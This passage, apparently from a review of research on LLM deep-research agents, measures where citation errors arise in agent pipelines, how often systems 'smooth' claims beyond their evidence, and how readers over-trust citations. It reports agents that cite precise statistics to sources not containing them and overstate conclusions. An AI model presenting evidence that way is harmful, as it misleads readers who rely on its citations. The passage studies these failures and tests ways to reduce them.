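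| AI-Q | orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | searcher, summaries of single pages | 0.9% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | searcher, summaries of single pages | 14.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

Models made few mistakes when condensing a single page but many when combining several. In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors in the final report were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. MS-Agent sometimes cited the reporter's notes instead of the original pages. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic cited to a source that doesn't contain it.

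The last column overstates the orchestrator's share of the errors. The tracing works backwards from the final report and stops at the first mistake it finds, so if the researcher and the orchestrator both mishandled a fact, it counts the error only against the orchestrator. The automatic verdicts also matched human ones exactly for only 76% of 50 sentences, so the smaller differences between stages are uncertain.

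The results suggested two simple changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator verbatim extracts instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. On 50 tasks, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts, and citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. With the instruction, recall rose to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. Report quality hardly changed in either case. Each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so a gain of five points is promising but could be partly chance. Unmodified AI-Q's recall had been 58.7% on the earlier 20 tasks, 5.8 points lower than on these 50, and that difference is larger than the gain from either change.

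### Lost qualifications

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) defines a smoothed claim as a conclusion from several pieces of evidence that is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole, although some of the pieces support at least part of it. A claim can be smoothed even when each of its parts has a supporting page.

In one case, a report concluded that generating images token by token, as language models generate text, was more promising than an approach based on Stable Diffusion. One paper it cited found that people preferred Emu3, a token-based model, to a diffusion model, but a table in the same paper showed Emu3 scoring lower than that diffusion model on a standard benchmark. An ordinary support check could find a passage that supports the conclusion and miss the benchmark result.

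To measure smoothing, the researchers extract a report's main conclusions. For each one, a language model searches all the cited documents for supporting evidence, and a second search looks for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion. After sorting the evidence by topic, a judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means that the claim is materially misleading, and 4 or more that the smoothing is severe. These are the results for ResearcherBench, the largest of the four test sets:

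| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The judge's score was within one point of a human annotator's on 93% of 73 claims. But the annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge had scored that high. Two human annotators also disagreed fairly often, so the ranking of the systems is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

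One likely cause is that the models rarely open the pages they cite. Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and otherwise worked from search extracts, typically under 600 characters. Sonnet 5 opened 2%. An extract may include a paper's main result but omit the conditions under which it holds.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested this explanation on 61 of the questions. They gave the models the full text of the documents they had cited, added an instruction to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or did both. The figures are the percentage of claims scoring 3 or more:

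| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| original report | 29.4 | 60.9 |
| instruction only | 25.7 | 44.2 |
| full documents only | 23.4 | 50.7 |
| both | 12.1 | 25.1 |

Together, the two changes more than halved the rate for both models. The reports got longer and had only slightly fewer conclusions, so the models hadn't simply stopped drawing them. However, the scale measures overstatement, so a model can also improve its score by hedging too much.

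### Reading more or repairing afterwards

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) also found, in a small experiment, that a model supports its claims better when it sees more of each source. A 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop wrote 63 research briefs, each on the question of a recent paper. The sources supported 45% of the cited claims when the model saw 400 characters of each retrieved source, and 58% when it saw 1,500. The text always came from the start of the document, so the longer excerpts may have helped by taking the model past the abstract.

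The model's choice of sources did not improve when its statements were better supported. It cited about 40% of the papers in the original paper's reference list regardless of how much text it received, because the retriever had found only 43% of them.

Chaganti also tried repairing finished briefs by deleting unsupported claims, rewriting them or changing their citations. In the original drafts, 44% of the cited claims were supported, and the repairs raised this to between 66% and 69%. But the briefs cited 39% of the right papers before the repairs and between 27% and 30% after them. The product of the two measures rose from 0.17 to between 0.18 and 0.20, at most a slight improvement. RARR and EFEC showed the same trade-off between support and content in much shorter answers.

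Revising a report with new evidence can improve it more than revising without it. Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their reports using supporting and limiting evidence from the smoothing test. On scoring criteria written by experts, Luna's reports gained 4.4 points and Sonnet 5's gained 12.0, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 when the models revised without new material. The revised reports were two to three times as long as the originals, which gave them more room to meet the criteria.

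### What readers can check

Ye and colleagues warned that wrong citations can be convincing. Li and Aral (2025) tested a similar concern in *Human Trust in AI Search*, a randomised experiment with a sample representative of the US population. Links and citations raised people's trust in AI-written search answers even when the citations were wrong or invented.

A quick check may add to this misplaced trust. Readers can spot a dead link by opening it and an irrelevant source by glancing at the page. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, GPT-5.4's citations would have passed both checks more than nine times in ten, but fewer than half of the cited pages supported the claim. Readers have to look for the particular fact on the page to discover this. Smoothing is even harder to detect, because the missing qualification may be in another cited document.

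Checking a few citations reveals little about the rest. A report from GPT-5's research mode has about 200 citations, of which about 40 are wrong, according to *DeepTRACE*'s averages. A reader who carefully checks five at random has roughly a 31% chance of finding no error (0.791⁵). A reader who does find an error still doesn't know which other citations are wrong.

A long list of sources can also give a false impression of thoroughness. YouChat's research mode listed 57 sources per answer and never cited two thirds of them. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues argue that excessive citation tires readers. They based their measures on an earlier study in which people used such systems and described the systems' failures.

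In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting the system's stated confidence made people less willing to trust or share an answer, whether that confidence was high or low. If readers react the same way to AGREE's list of unsupported statements, they may discount the whole answer, including its well-supported sentences. But the effect may differ because the list identifies particular sentences that lack a source, rather than giving a confidence level.

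A cautious tone doesn't mean that an answer is balanced. *DeepTRACE* counted an answer to a debate question as overconfident if it gave only one side and used the most confident language. By that definition, none of the answers from Copilot's Think Deeper mode were overconfident, but 94.8% of them gave only one side.
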